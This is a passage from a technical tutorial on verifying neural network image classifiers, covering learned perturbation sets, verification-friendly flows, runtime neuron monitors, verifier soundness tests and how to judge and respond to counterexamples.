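
| Latent dimensions | Cube, ±3 | Cube, ±5 | Ball, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 99.9995% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.994% | about $10^{-13}$% |
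| 512 | 25% | 99.97% | practically none |

The main experiment used two latent dimensions and $c = 3$, so its cube contained 99.5% of the latent distribution's probability mass. The DroNet generators had 512 latent dimensions, where a cube with the same $c$ would contain only a quarter of the mass. A cube in 100 dimensions needs $c = 3.9$ to contain 99%.

A large cube has a different drawback. In 100 dimensions, 95% of Gaussian points have a length between 8.6 and 11.4, but the corners of the ±5 cube are 50 from the origin. The decoder was not trained on points that far out, and its output there may be arbitrary. If a counterexample has a latent point of length 30, the fault is more likely in the generator than in the classifier. Engineers can check this length before looking at the image.

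These percentages also apply only to images that the generator produces. The generator takes two latent numbers, so its images form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. A real photograph of a boot will almost certainly lie off this surface, where the proof does not hold.

One could widen the set of generated images by adding pixel noise, as with a hand-written transformation. To cover real images, the noise bound ε would have to be at least as large as the generator's error on them. Where the generator blurs a sharp edge between 0 and 1, its output passes through 0.5, so the error there is about 0.5. Allowing that much noise would bring back the static that the generator was supposed to exclude.

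### VeriFlow

A flow is an invertible network $F$, so every image has exactly one latent point. It has as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values, so its outputs are not confined to a thin surface. *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (AAAI 2026), presents a flow designed for verification. The user chooses a share of the probability, say 90%, and linear constraints exactly describe the most probable region that contains that share.

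The construction starts from the rule for how a flow changes probability density:

$$p(x) = p_B\bigl(F^{-1}(x)\bigr)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial F^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Here $p_B$ is the density of the latent points, and the determinant measures how much $F$ compresses the space around $x$. In most flows the determinant varies, so a latent point with high density can correspond to an image with low density. Suppose a one-dimensional flow maps latent points to images by multiplying positive numbers by 10 and leaving negative ones unchanged, with the latent density $\tfrac12 e^{-|z|}$. The point $z = 0.1$ has a higher latent density than $z = -2$, but its image has a density of 0.045, while the image of $z = -2$ has a density of 0.068.

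VeriFlow keeps the determinant constant, so the order never changes. Its main building block, additive coupling, splits the pixels into two groups, leaves one unchanged and adds a function of that group to the other. This step preserves volume and can be undone by subtracting the same function. If a ReLU network computes the function, $F$ is piecewise linear, which verifiers can handle.

The remaining choice is the latent distribution. For a Laplacian, the density is proportional to $e^{-\|z\|_1}$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latent numbers. The most probable latent points are therefore those with the smallest sum, and the most probable images with total probability $q$ are

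$$\{F(z) : \|z\|_1 \le r(q)\},$$

where $r(q)$ is the radius that holds a share $q$ of the latent points. This set of latent points is called an ℓ1 ball. It has flat sides, unlike a round ball, so linear constraints can describe it.

For example, suppose a flow maps a latent point $(z_1, z_2)$ to a two-pixel image with $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_2 + \max(0, z_1)$. Half of the probability lies within $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 1.68$. The image (1, 1.5) comes from the latent point (1, 0.5), where $|z_1| + |z_2| = 1.5$, so it belongs to the most probable half. The image (1, −0.5) is closer to the origin, but it comes from (1, −1.5), where $|z_1| + |z_2| = 2.5$, so it lies outside that half.

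Abu Zaid and colleagues combine this with local robustness. For every image $F(z)$ in the region and every image $x'$ within ε of it, the classifier must give both the same label. One proof would then cover all these images and everything within ε of them, whereas ordinary local robustness needs a separate proof for each image.

One experiment applied this approach to handwritten zeros at the full 28 × 28 pixels, using a two-layer classifier that was 91% accurate. The latent distribution had level sets of the same shape as a Laplacian's but a different spread. The verifier Marabou completed the proof in 3.7 seconds. In that time, Marabou could check about 170 sampled images one at a time, and α,β-CROWN about 160.

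But the verifier behaved erratically with several networks in one query, so the proof covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended region. The noise bound was 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. The experiment shows that such a query can run, but the time needed for the full region is unknown.

"Less than 1%" could be far less, because a box inside an ℓ1 ball with many dimensions covers very little of it. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used 10 × 10 pixel images and targeted the most probable 1%. For a Laplacian with 100 dimensions, the ball holding that 1% has a radius of 78. The largest centred box inside it allows each latent number only ±0.78 and holds about $3 \times 10^{-27}$ of the probability. *VeriFlow* also proved its property for only part of the ball, because the verifier ERAN needed an input set with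 a simpler shape.

A latent distribution whose level sets are cubes would remove the mismatch, but early experiments suggested that it fits the data less well. Another option is to use a verifier that accepts the ball as input. The star sets in NNV allow linear constraints on their coefficients, so they can represent the ball with one extra variable per dimension.

Describing the region exactly makes verification slower. A flow for a 28 × 28 image has 784 free inputs, so splitting the input range is no longer practical. In the 10 × 10 experiments, Marabou hit its 200-second time limit on an input set that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. The 2026 version also trains flows on CIFAR-10 photographs, but its verification experiments cover only handwritten zeros.

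In 2024, Abu Zaid and colleagues also used the flow to look for overconfidence on rare inputs. They restricted the search to the outer part of the distribution, excluding the outermost 1%, and checked whether the classifier's confidence was always low there. They found counterexamples, which were oddly drawn digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence. Without the flow, the counterexamples to the same property looked like visual noise.

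### Filtering images with an autoencoder

Instead of generating images, one can let the verifier search all images and discard the implausible ones. Xie and colleagues do this with an autoencoder $g$, a network trained to compress an image and restore it. It usually restores images like its training data well and others badly, so the property becomes

$$\text{for all } x: \quad \|g(x) - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; P(f(x)).$$

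The images that pass this filter form a layer with some thickness, so they can include real photographs as well as perfect reconstructions. The verifier has to handle both $f$ and $g$ on the same input, and every pixel remains a free variable.

Xie and colleagues call the general approach neuro-symbolic verification, because one network forms part of the specification for another. They ran 2,200 tasks with a modified version of Marabou on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For the property with the autoencoder, they shrank the digits to 14 × 14 pixels and the signs to 16 × 16, and both networks had a single hidden layer of 10 neurons. Every task for this property ended in a counterexample. The property required high confidence on every plausible image of a class, and the classifiers had not been trained for that. The two counterexamples shown in the paper look much more like digits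 than those found without the filter.

In another test, a second network detected one particular class, and the classifier had to agree whenever the detector fired. All the traffic-sign classifiers passed, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the low resolution. A property of this form also holds if the detector never fires, so before trusting such a proof, an engineer should use the verifier to find at least one input that makes the detector fire, and look at it.

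A filter can also accept images that the camera never produces. For example, an autoencoder may accept a blank grey image because it is easy to compress and restore. Raising ε admits more real photographs but also more of these images.

### Knowing the correct label

Neither a single generator for all types of clothing nor an autoencoder provides the correct label for an image, so the DFV properties compare scores with each other instead of requiring the correct label. VeriFlow trains a separate flow for each digit, which provides a label, but that label is correct only if each flow generates only its own digit.

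Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start from a real image with a known label and learn only the change. Their generator is a conditional VAE, which receives the original image $x$ together with $z$. Following Wong and Kolter, they define the perturbation set as

$$S(x) = \{G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta\}.$$

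Two small networks compute the centre $\mu(x)$ and the spread $\sigma(x)$ of the latent points that suit the image $x$. The training data are pairs of a clean and a changed image, such as a street sign without and with snow. The competition benchmark dist_shift has the same structure.

Most image generators end in a sigmoid, which has no linear pieces. Wu and colleagues enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample that exists only because the lines are loose, they add a bent line at that point to exclude it and run the verifier again. They tighten the bounds only where necessary, which keeps the problem small. On one pair of MNIST networks, this raised the average certified δ from 0.139 to 0.157.

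For each kind of change, they tested the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. These are some of the numbers certified:

| Data | Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
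| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because δ is measured in units of the spread that each generator has learned. A δ of 0.5 also covers very little of the distribution. With the eight latent numbers of dist_shift, half a standard deviation in each direction contains at most 0.05% of the Gaussian's probability, so even the right-hand column may cover only changes close to the generator's average one. Most of the changes in the table have formulas, so the prefix networks of the previous section could handle them with exact parameters such as degrees, whereas fog needs a learned model.

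Training on the expected change raised the share of images that could be certified. For shear at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of the images for an ordinarily trained digit classifier and 86.6% for one trained on images with learned changes. These figures concern a single rival class. Accuracy on the generated images was a poor guide to the certified rate, since two other training methods had almost the same accuracy, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified rates of 37.0% and 73.8%.

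In the competition's cGAN benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator takes a requested distance and four latent numbers and produces an image, and a discriminator uses that image to estimate the distance. The requested distance serves as the correct answer, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the requested one. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, but only the generator's five input numbers can vary. A proof shows that the two networks agree about the distance, but because they were trained together, they may agree on an image in which a person would judge the distance differently.

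The LinearizeNN benchmark joins an image generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes as inputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier checks that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula over a range of positions. Because the combined network generates the image internally, engineers can study how the controller's output depends on the aircraft's position.

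### Limits inside the network

Training data can also constrain the activations inside the classifier, which removes the need for a generator. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses neural activation patterns, which mark each ReLU as on, off or free. Images of the same class tend to switch on the same neurons, so one can record the common pattern from training images and use the verifier to try to prove that every input with this pattern gets that class's label.

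In the toy margin $0.1 + h - 0.8z$ from the first section, with $h = \max(0, z)$, a pattern that requires the neuron to be on makes $z$ positive and the margin $0.1 + 0.2z$. This is above zero for every positive $z$, however large, so the region needs no ε. Fixing the neuron also means the verifier doesn't have to split on it. The margin is also positive when the neuron is off, so the pattern can leave the neuron free and cover more inputs. Geng and colleagues search for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible. Their basic method frees one neuron at a time and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds, much as VeriX does with pixels.

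Geng and colleagues use the example of a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which takes sensor readings instead of images as input. Ordinary boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the correct advice is a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.61%, and one learned from the whole region covered 26.36%. Freeing neurons raised the coverage to 32.43%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate which neurons matter but could not verify the result.

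An activation pattern does not exclude static, because static can activate the same neurons as a photograph. It can also exclude the images that most need checking, because the pattern comes from the network under test, and a photograph that the network gets wrong may well produce a different pattern and so fall outside the proof. The important measure is the share of new, real images that match the pattern, including those the network gets wrong.

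Cheng and colleagues use a monitor to detect images that the verification does not cover while the car is in use. Audi's network takes a road image and suggests the next point to steer towards. They chose a layer near the output and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. The verifier assumed that each neuron stays within its recorded range, for example −0.1 to 0.6, so it had to analyse only the few layers after the chosen one. In the car, the monitor raises a warning if any neuron's value falls outside its range.

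If the monitor raises no alarm, the proof applies to the image, whether or not the image resembles the training data. Unlike a guarantee based on a generator, this one doesn't require assuming that a model of the data is complete.

Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so the team also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. They could then prove that the network never outputs a steering direction far to the left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove the same for going straight, and they suspect that the cause is a flaw in the network itself.

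A small extra network learns to detect the condition "the road bends right" from the same layer. The proof doesn't cover images where this network misses a right bend, so if that happens for 2% of all images, those 2% have no guarantee. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the extra network did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that the late layers have already discarded information that isn't needed for steering.

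The monitor will also raise some false alarms. If new images come from the same source as the $n$ training images, the chance that a given neuron's value falls outside its recorded range is about $2/(n+1)$. With 10,000 training images and 100 neurons, up to 2% of these new images would trigger a false alarm. Wider ranges reduce this rate but make the proof harder.

### Measuring what the generator misses

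The main objection to all the learned preconditions is that the proof is only as reliable as the model of the data. Wu and colleagues accept this, but reply that a counterexample is still useful, because the classifier is wrong if the image looks right, and the generator needs more training data in that area if it doesn't. They want people to inspect both the learned changes and the counterexamples.

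The reply is convincing when verification fails, because there is a counterexample image to inspect. When verification succeeds, there is no such image. A generator that never produces snow makes the proof easier, and nothing in the result shows the omission. This is the coverage problem again, and it is harder to detect in a learned set than in one defined by a formula. A reader can see in a formula that brightness may change by 0.1, but can't tell from a decoder's weights that it omits motorcycles.

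Training the generator on the classifier's data makes this worse, because the same images are then missing from both training sets. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on a different dataset, and preferably giving it a different architecture.

Engineers can measure the gap with Wong and Kolter's coverage test, using real images that the generator has not seen. The error for such an image $\tilde{x}$ is its distance from the closest image in the verified region:

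$$e(\tilde{x}) = \min_{z \in Z} \|G(z) - \tilde{x}\|_\infty.$$

With a VAE, the encoder supplies an initial $z$, which gradient descent improves while keeping it inside $Z$. If the proof also allows pixel noise up to ε, it covers every image with $e(\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$. The search may miss the best $z$, so it can underestimate coverage but not overestimate it. Each image that remains uncovered can be checked with an ordinary local robustness query.

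A flow needs no search because running it backwards gives the latent point, and the image is covered if $\|F^{-1}(\tilde{x})\|_1 \le r$. Abu Zaid and colleagues recommend adjusting $r$ on separate data until the region holds the intended share of real images. In their flow for images of zeros, the distances from the origin matched the theory well, but the directions did not, and only about half of the 784 latent numbers passed a test for being positive as often as negative. They conclude that the region contains the real images but probably also some that don't belong to the data. Including extra images is less serious than leaving real ones out.

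The number of test images limits what such a measurement can establish. If the generator covers all of 1,000 independent images, one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of images from that source. Overall coverage can also be high even when the generator misses an entire condition. If 30 of the 1,000 images show the road at night and the generator misses all of those but no others, coverage is 97% overall and zero at night. Coverage is therefore worth reporting separately for each condition on the list of plausible changes.

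Test images from the same source as the training data have the same gaps. If all the recordings come from one summer, measured coverage can be perfect even though nobody has tested images with snow. Finding such gaps requires images from another season, place or camera.

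## Running the check and responding to counterexamples

Once the perturbation set is written down, the engineer can run the check in this order:

1. Test that the set is not empty and that it contains the original image and known real variants of it.
2. Attack the network within exactly that set.
3. Run the verifier if the attack finds nothing.
4. Replay any counterexample on the deployed network.
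5. Have people judge it.

The first two steps usually take seconds, and they catch mistakes that would make a long verifier run worthless.

### From the query to a judged counterexample

A property holds trivially when no image satisfies the input constraints. If someone swaps two bounds and requires a pixel to be at least 0.45 and at most 0.35, the verifier reports "unsatisfiable", just as it does for a robust network. Rerunning the query without the negated postcondition catches this mistake, because the verifier should then return an image if the input constraints are consistent.

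The known variants are real photographs of the same object, such as a sign before and after a muddy week. Wong and Kolter's coverage test checks whether the set contains a close match for each one. Any photograph inside the set that the network misclassifies is already a counterexample.

For a masked set, the attack has to clip each pixel to its own bounds after every step. For a prefix network, it should update the parameters instead of the pixels. Some people attack the whole image and then erase the changes outside the mask. The result lies in the set, but this attack is weaker than it looks because the changes to the object were optimized to work together with the erased background changes.

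It makes sense to start the verifier with quick bounds and save branch and bound for the images they leave undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs only an attack followed by bound propagation, so the queries it resolves are the easy ones.

The verifier works on an exported copy of the network, while the deployed system may also crop, resize, compress and round. The engineer should therefore save the counterexample in the format the camera delivers and replay it through the whole deployed system. If the image no longer violates the property once its pixels are rounded to 256 levels, the system cannot receive the original counterexample, but it may be able to receive another one nearby, so the query remains open. If the query uses a prefix network, the engineer should also recompute the image with the original image-processing code, since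 a mismatch means that the prefix is wrong. The verifier's output code can also fail. The competition tool Agate did poorly in 2026 partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

The judges should not know the network's prediction. They should say which labels they would accept, with "can't tell" as an option, and whether the camera could have produced the image. An automatic score, such as the reconstruction similarity used with DFV, can sort a long list of counterexamples but doesn't replace either judgment.

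### What a timeout permits one to say

A timeout or "unknown" result means the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample. In the Airbus study, the verifier proved 235 of 1,097 images robust to noise of 0.05, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 unresolved. The share of robust images is therefore between 21% and 70%. Leaving out the unresolved images would give 42%, which is correct only if they are robust as often as the resolved ones, and there is no reason to expect that.

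Timeouts are also common on robust networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems whose answer they knew in advance. One construction passes each input $x$ through

$$t + \max(0,\, \alpha - x) + \max(0,\, x - \beta),$$

which equals $t$ for every $x$ between α and β. If the permitted range lies between α and β, the layers that follow always receive the same input, so their output cannot change, however large they are. Five verifiers had ten minutes per problem:

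| Verifier | Proved | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

If the verifier times out, it may already have proved the property for a smaller ε, for part of a brightness range or against some of the rival classes. Each of these results can be reported as a certificate for the narrower claim.

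Troxell and colleagues also propose measurements that help explain a timeout. One is the difference between the smallest margin found by sampling and the lower bound from interval propagation, divided by the sampled margin. In the toy network from the first section, the smallest margin is 0.1 and the interval bound is −0.7, so the result is 8. For 16 problems from an older MNIST benchmark, it was at least 200,000, which suggests the bounds were extremely loose. A tighter method, or a network trained for verification, might help with such problems.

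Another measurement estimates how many inputs the margin effectively depends on. It divides the square of the sum of the absolute slopes by the sum of their squares. For the four-pixel classifier this gives 6.5² / 14.25, or about 3, and with only the object free it gives 9 / 5 = 1.8. When the number is in the hundreds, splitting the input range is unlikely to work. If a sampled margin is very small, a counterexample may be close, so it is worth running a longer attack before giving the verifier more time.

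### Numerical traps

The four-pixel classifier has a certified radius of about 0.0923 for the whole image. At ε = 0.0923 exactly, the smallest margin is 0.6 − 6.5 · 0.0923 = 0.00005, so the property holds. If a checker lets each pixel exceed its bound by 0.0001, the margin can fall to −0.0006 and the property fails. One tool could prove the original property while another returned a "counterexample", and a judge who allowed this tolerance would have to call both correct.

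This is why the 2026 competition requires every input to meet the specification without tolerance. Ladner and colleagues kept a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's outputs, because two programs that run the same network can round slightly differently or add numbers in a different order. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points, but it doesn't count as evidence against a tool that proved the property. In the example, the worst permitted image has a margin of 0.00005, so it would be a counterexample of this kind.

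The organisers run every counterexample with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which makes the decisions reproducible. They acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently in other software. An engineer cares about the result in the software that runs in the car or the scanner.

Proofs have the same weakness, since many verifiers reason about real numbers and the deployed network doesn't. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU. With other tools, one can ask for a little more than a positive margin:

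```
; negated postcondition: the margin is 0.001 or less
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.001))
```

If the exported and deployed networks never differed by more than 0.0002 on thousands of images, this leaves room for rounding. The difference is only measured, so the step from the model to the device is still unproven. A deployed network with 8-bit weights is a different function and needs its own verification.

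Writing bounds with too few decimals causes a more ordinary error. An ε of 8/255 is about 0.03137. Shortening it to 0.0313 excludes changes of eight grey levels, so for 8-bit images the proof covers changes of at most seven. Rounding outward to 0.0314 is safe for a proof, but any counterexample then has to be checked against the exact bounds.

### When the verifier is wrong

Replaying a counterexample on the network shows within seconds if it is false, but no comparable check exists for a proof. Comparing verifiers can't show whether a proof is correct when one tool claims it and no other finds a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks with hidden counterexamples. Part of the training loss makes the network give a wrong answer, by a very small margin, at one chosen point near the edge of each ε-ball. The rest is adversarial training,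 which makes the network answer correctly at the points an attack tries.

The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, none of which were found by attacks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point and found it was below 0.001. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no counterexample exists, although ordinary training would rarely hide one so well.

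Three verifiers produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both used the auto_LiRPA library, which returned wrong bounds without warning when the windows overlapped. When α,β-CROWN split on neurons, it "proved" 10 of the 20 false properties on these networks. The developers have since fixed the library. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

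α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were wrong in the same way for the same reason, so their agreement would not have been reassuring here. A second verifier is useful only if it shares little code with the first.

The tests by Troxell and colleagues mostly exposed the opposite error. Their problems were all supposed to be robust, yet three tools claimed eight counterexamples between them. Many of these wrong claims came from numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 99.9% of the radius at which the network fails. The label "provably robust" slightly overstates the evidence for the 22 polynomial networks in the set, because the tests relied on a numerical search from 50 starting points instead of a proof.

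They also found a bug that can produce false proofs and matters for almost every image query. In one verifier, which the paper does not name, a preliminary step mishandled the "or" between the rival classes in the negated postcondition and returned the result for the last class only. If a 7 could be misclassified as a 1 but not as a 9, and 9 came last, the tool could wrongly declare the network robust. The developers have fixed this bug as well. Running a separate query for each rival class avoids the problem.

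An engineer can borrow the idea of a planted counterexample to test the verifier. The engineer takes an image on which the network is known to fail, widens the bounds to include it, and runs the verifier with the attack switched off. The verifier may time out, but it must not report a proof. The test is most useful with the same layers, mask and prefix as the real query, since errors tend to occur in unusual combinations of these. Some verifiers can also write out a proof that a separate program checks, but Zhou and colleagues note that this approach works only for the verifier it was built for.

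### How often a counterexample is a false positive

A counterexample can be numerically correct and still not be a mistake by the network. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (OVERLAY workshop, October 2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They define an oracle as a domain expert who may give an image several labels, and they call a counterexample a false positive if the network's answer is one of those labels.

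They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 random images from each dataset and ordinary ε-balls with ε set to 0.03 or 0.05. No expert could look at thousands of counterexamples, so a group of other classifiers took the expert's place. The group had nine classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and it accepted a label if about 30% of them chose it.

The study reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. These match the counts for one network from each dataset, at ε = 0.03. Adding up all the counts gives 5.7% and 3.4%. For those same two networks, the team also inspected the counterexamples by hand:

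| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the classifiers | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (1.95%) |
| Of these, real errors on inspection | 13 | 4 |
| False positives the classifiers had missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after inspection | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST after inspection, but this doesn't match its counts or its figure of 88.63% for real errors. Whichever figure is right, the classifiers missed more than half of the false positives. They also labelled some real errors as false positives, perhaps because networks trained on the same data make similar mistakes.

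Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to allow any label that the group of classifiers accepted for the original image. A counterexample now had to receive a label outside that set. For one image that could be a 4 or a 9, the verifier had first returned a counterexample classified as 4. Under the new property, it returned one classified as 8. On the MNIST network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.22%).

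The team concludes that ordinary local robustness is too strict and keeps verifiers from certifying networks that an expert would trust. The counts support this only weakly. The number of proved images rose from 294 to 307, out of 993. False positives fell by 57, but real errors rose by 44, because most of the former false positives also had a worse counterexample, which the verifier found once the excusable one no longer counted.

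The MNIST networks had at most about 1,500 neurons, and the new property was inspected by hand on only one of them. The rates also depend on ε. Few digits become ambiguous at 0.03, but at 0.4 Tramèr and colleagues turned most of the digits they edited by hand into different digits. A mask that allows large changes to a digit's strokes could well produce more false positives than this study found.

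### Correcting the set, the labels or the network

The judges' answers determine what to do next:

| Judges' finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The camera could not produce this image | Correct the set |
| It could, and the network's answer is acceptable | Correct the accepted labels |
| It could, and the network's answer is wrong | Retrain |
| It could, but nobody can read it | Move it to a separate requirement, such as low confidence |

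A correction to the set should be based on a fact about the world that holds for any network. If a counterexample contains pixels brighter than white, the transformation needs clipping. If mud appears as a fine checkerboard, the set should allow only similar changes to neighbouring pixels. Excluding a single pixel or image just because it produced a counterexample doesn't meet this standard.

To accept two labels, the query has to require that some other class scores at least as high as both. For a digit that could be a 4 or a 9:

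```
(assert (or (and (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,4]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,9]))
            (and (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,4]) (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,9]))
            ; ... and so on for 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7
            (and (>= Y[0,8] Y[0,4]) (>= Y[0,8] Y[0,9]))))
```

Accepting both labels loosens the property over the whole set, so the network may also call a clear 9 a 4. One way to limit this is to keep the strict property at a small ε and accept both labels only at a larger one. Some confusions are also more harmful than others. An ambiguous digit in a postcode can have two acceptable labels, but "60 km/h" should never be accepted for a stop sign, however dirty the sign is.

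### Shrinking the mask until the proof succeeds

Freezing the pixels that caused a counterexample can hide the fault that the check was supposed to find. When every pixel can change, the four-pixel classifier fails at ε = 0.15, with a margin of −0.375. Freezing pixel 4 raises the smallest margin to 0.075, and the verifier returns a proof. But pixel 4 is part of the background and has the largest weight in the classifier, so the new mask hides the classifier's reliance on the background.

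Any network passes verification when the mask freezes every pixel, so a proof means little if the mask was chosen to make it succeed. Searching for such a mask is a legitimate way to build a verified explanation, but the result describes the network, not plausible changes to the image such as dirt on a sign.

The best protection is to fix the set before anyone runs the verifier, with a written reason for each bound. Later changes are often necessary, and a log should record each one with the old set, the new set, the counterexample that prompted it and the name of whoever approved it. The log should also include failed runs, because readers will judge a proof that took eleven revisions differently from one that succeeded at the first attempt.

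After a revision, the set should still contain all the known real variants from the first step. If a new mask excludes a photograph of a muddy sign that the old one included, the revision has removed a change that occurs in real images.

Finally, the engineer should test the revised set on images that weren't used to revise it. If 90% of the images used for the revisions now have a proof but only 70% of new images do, the engineer has probably fitted the set to the first group. The new images can be used for this test only once, since revising the set again in response to the results would fit it to them as well. For masks drawn by hand, the drawing rule, such as "the sign face plus two pixels", has to work on new images, and somebody who hasn't seen the verifier's results should apply it.

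The same precautions apply to accepted labels, which people should choose by looking at the original images without seeing the network's answers. Otherwise the list of labels can grow until any output satisfies the property.

### Retraining with a mask

If the network is wrong, the engineer can add the counterexamples to the training data, which often teaches the network about those images and little else. Certified training goes further by putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, combined it with masks in which a person marks the irrelevant features of each training image, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Their method, IBP-Ex, minimises

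$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \ell(\tilde f(x), y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\tilde f$ contains the worst scores that interval propagation allows when every marked pixel may change by up to κ. These are the lowest score for the correct class $y$ and the highest score for every other class. A regional property whose mask marks the irrelevant pixels permits the same changes.

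In the four-pixel example, marking the background gives a worst margin of 0.6 − 3.5κ. Training can raise this margin by shrinking the weights on pixels 3 and 4. If their absolute values fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 3 to 0.4, and the margin on the original image stayed at 0.6, the worst margin would be 0.6 − 0.5κ, and no legal change to the background could alter the answer.

Earlier methods penalised the slope of the output with respect to the marked pixels, which controls the network only very close to each training image. For the margin $0.2 - 3\max(0, x - 0.6)$ from the discussion of saliency maps, the slope at $x = 0.5$ is zero, so the penalty is zero too. The interval bound for κ = 0.2 is −0.1, so IBP-Ex still corrects the network.

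Heo and colleagues tested this on four datasets:

- **Decoy-MNIST** places a simple coloured pattern that reveals the label next to each digit. In the test images the pattern belongs to a different label.
- **Plant** contains healthy and diseased leaves, and ordinary networks rely on the background.
- **ISIC** contains skin lesions, and half of the harmless ones have a coloured patch beside them.
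- **Salient-Imagenet** contains photographs with irrelevant regions that people have approved. The experiment used about 600 images from six classes.

The table gives the percent accuracy on the worst group of test images. For Salient-Imagenet, it gives a score for how much more the network depends on the relevant region than on the irrelevant one. PGD-Ex attacks the marked pixels instead of computing an interval bound, so it gives no guaranteed bound.

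| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient-Imagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Slope penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| PGD-Ex and slope penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| IBP-Ex and slope penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

The combinations did best overall. Heo and colleagues explain that robust training works poorly when a large part of the image is irrelevant, as half of the image is in Decoy-MNIST. The slope penalty suppresses that half but also weakens the response to the digit.

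On ISIC, IBP-Ex raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 68.4%. The worst-group figure doesn't show that accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 67.7%, so a hospital might prefer the original network. These figures are accuracies, not certificates. The bound in the loss applies only to the training images, so a new image still needs a verifier run, and certificates for the old weights no longer apply. Interval bounds work poorly on large networks, and the table has no IBP-Ex result for Salient-Imagenet, where the network was a ResNet-18.

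*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), by some of the same researchers, presents Cert-R⁴, which uses interval bounds to limit the slope everywhere in the marked region instead of only at the training image. On the plant images, its worst-group accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for IBP-Ex with the slope penalty. On the original Decoy-MNIST, rather than Heo and colleagues' modified version, the figures were 94.7% and 88.1%. On ISIC, the two methods were almost equal. Cert-R⁴ again has no result for Salient-Imagenet.

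An interval bound on the scores already covers every change in the region, however curved the function is, so Ghitu and colleagues' argument that IBP-Ex overlooks higher-order effects is unconvincing. Their experiments with missing masks are more useful. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R⁴ kept its accuracy as masks were removed, as long as some remained, and the team found that mask quality mattered more than quantity. An engineer with a limited budget is therefore better off drawing a few hundred careful masks than thousands of rough ones.

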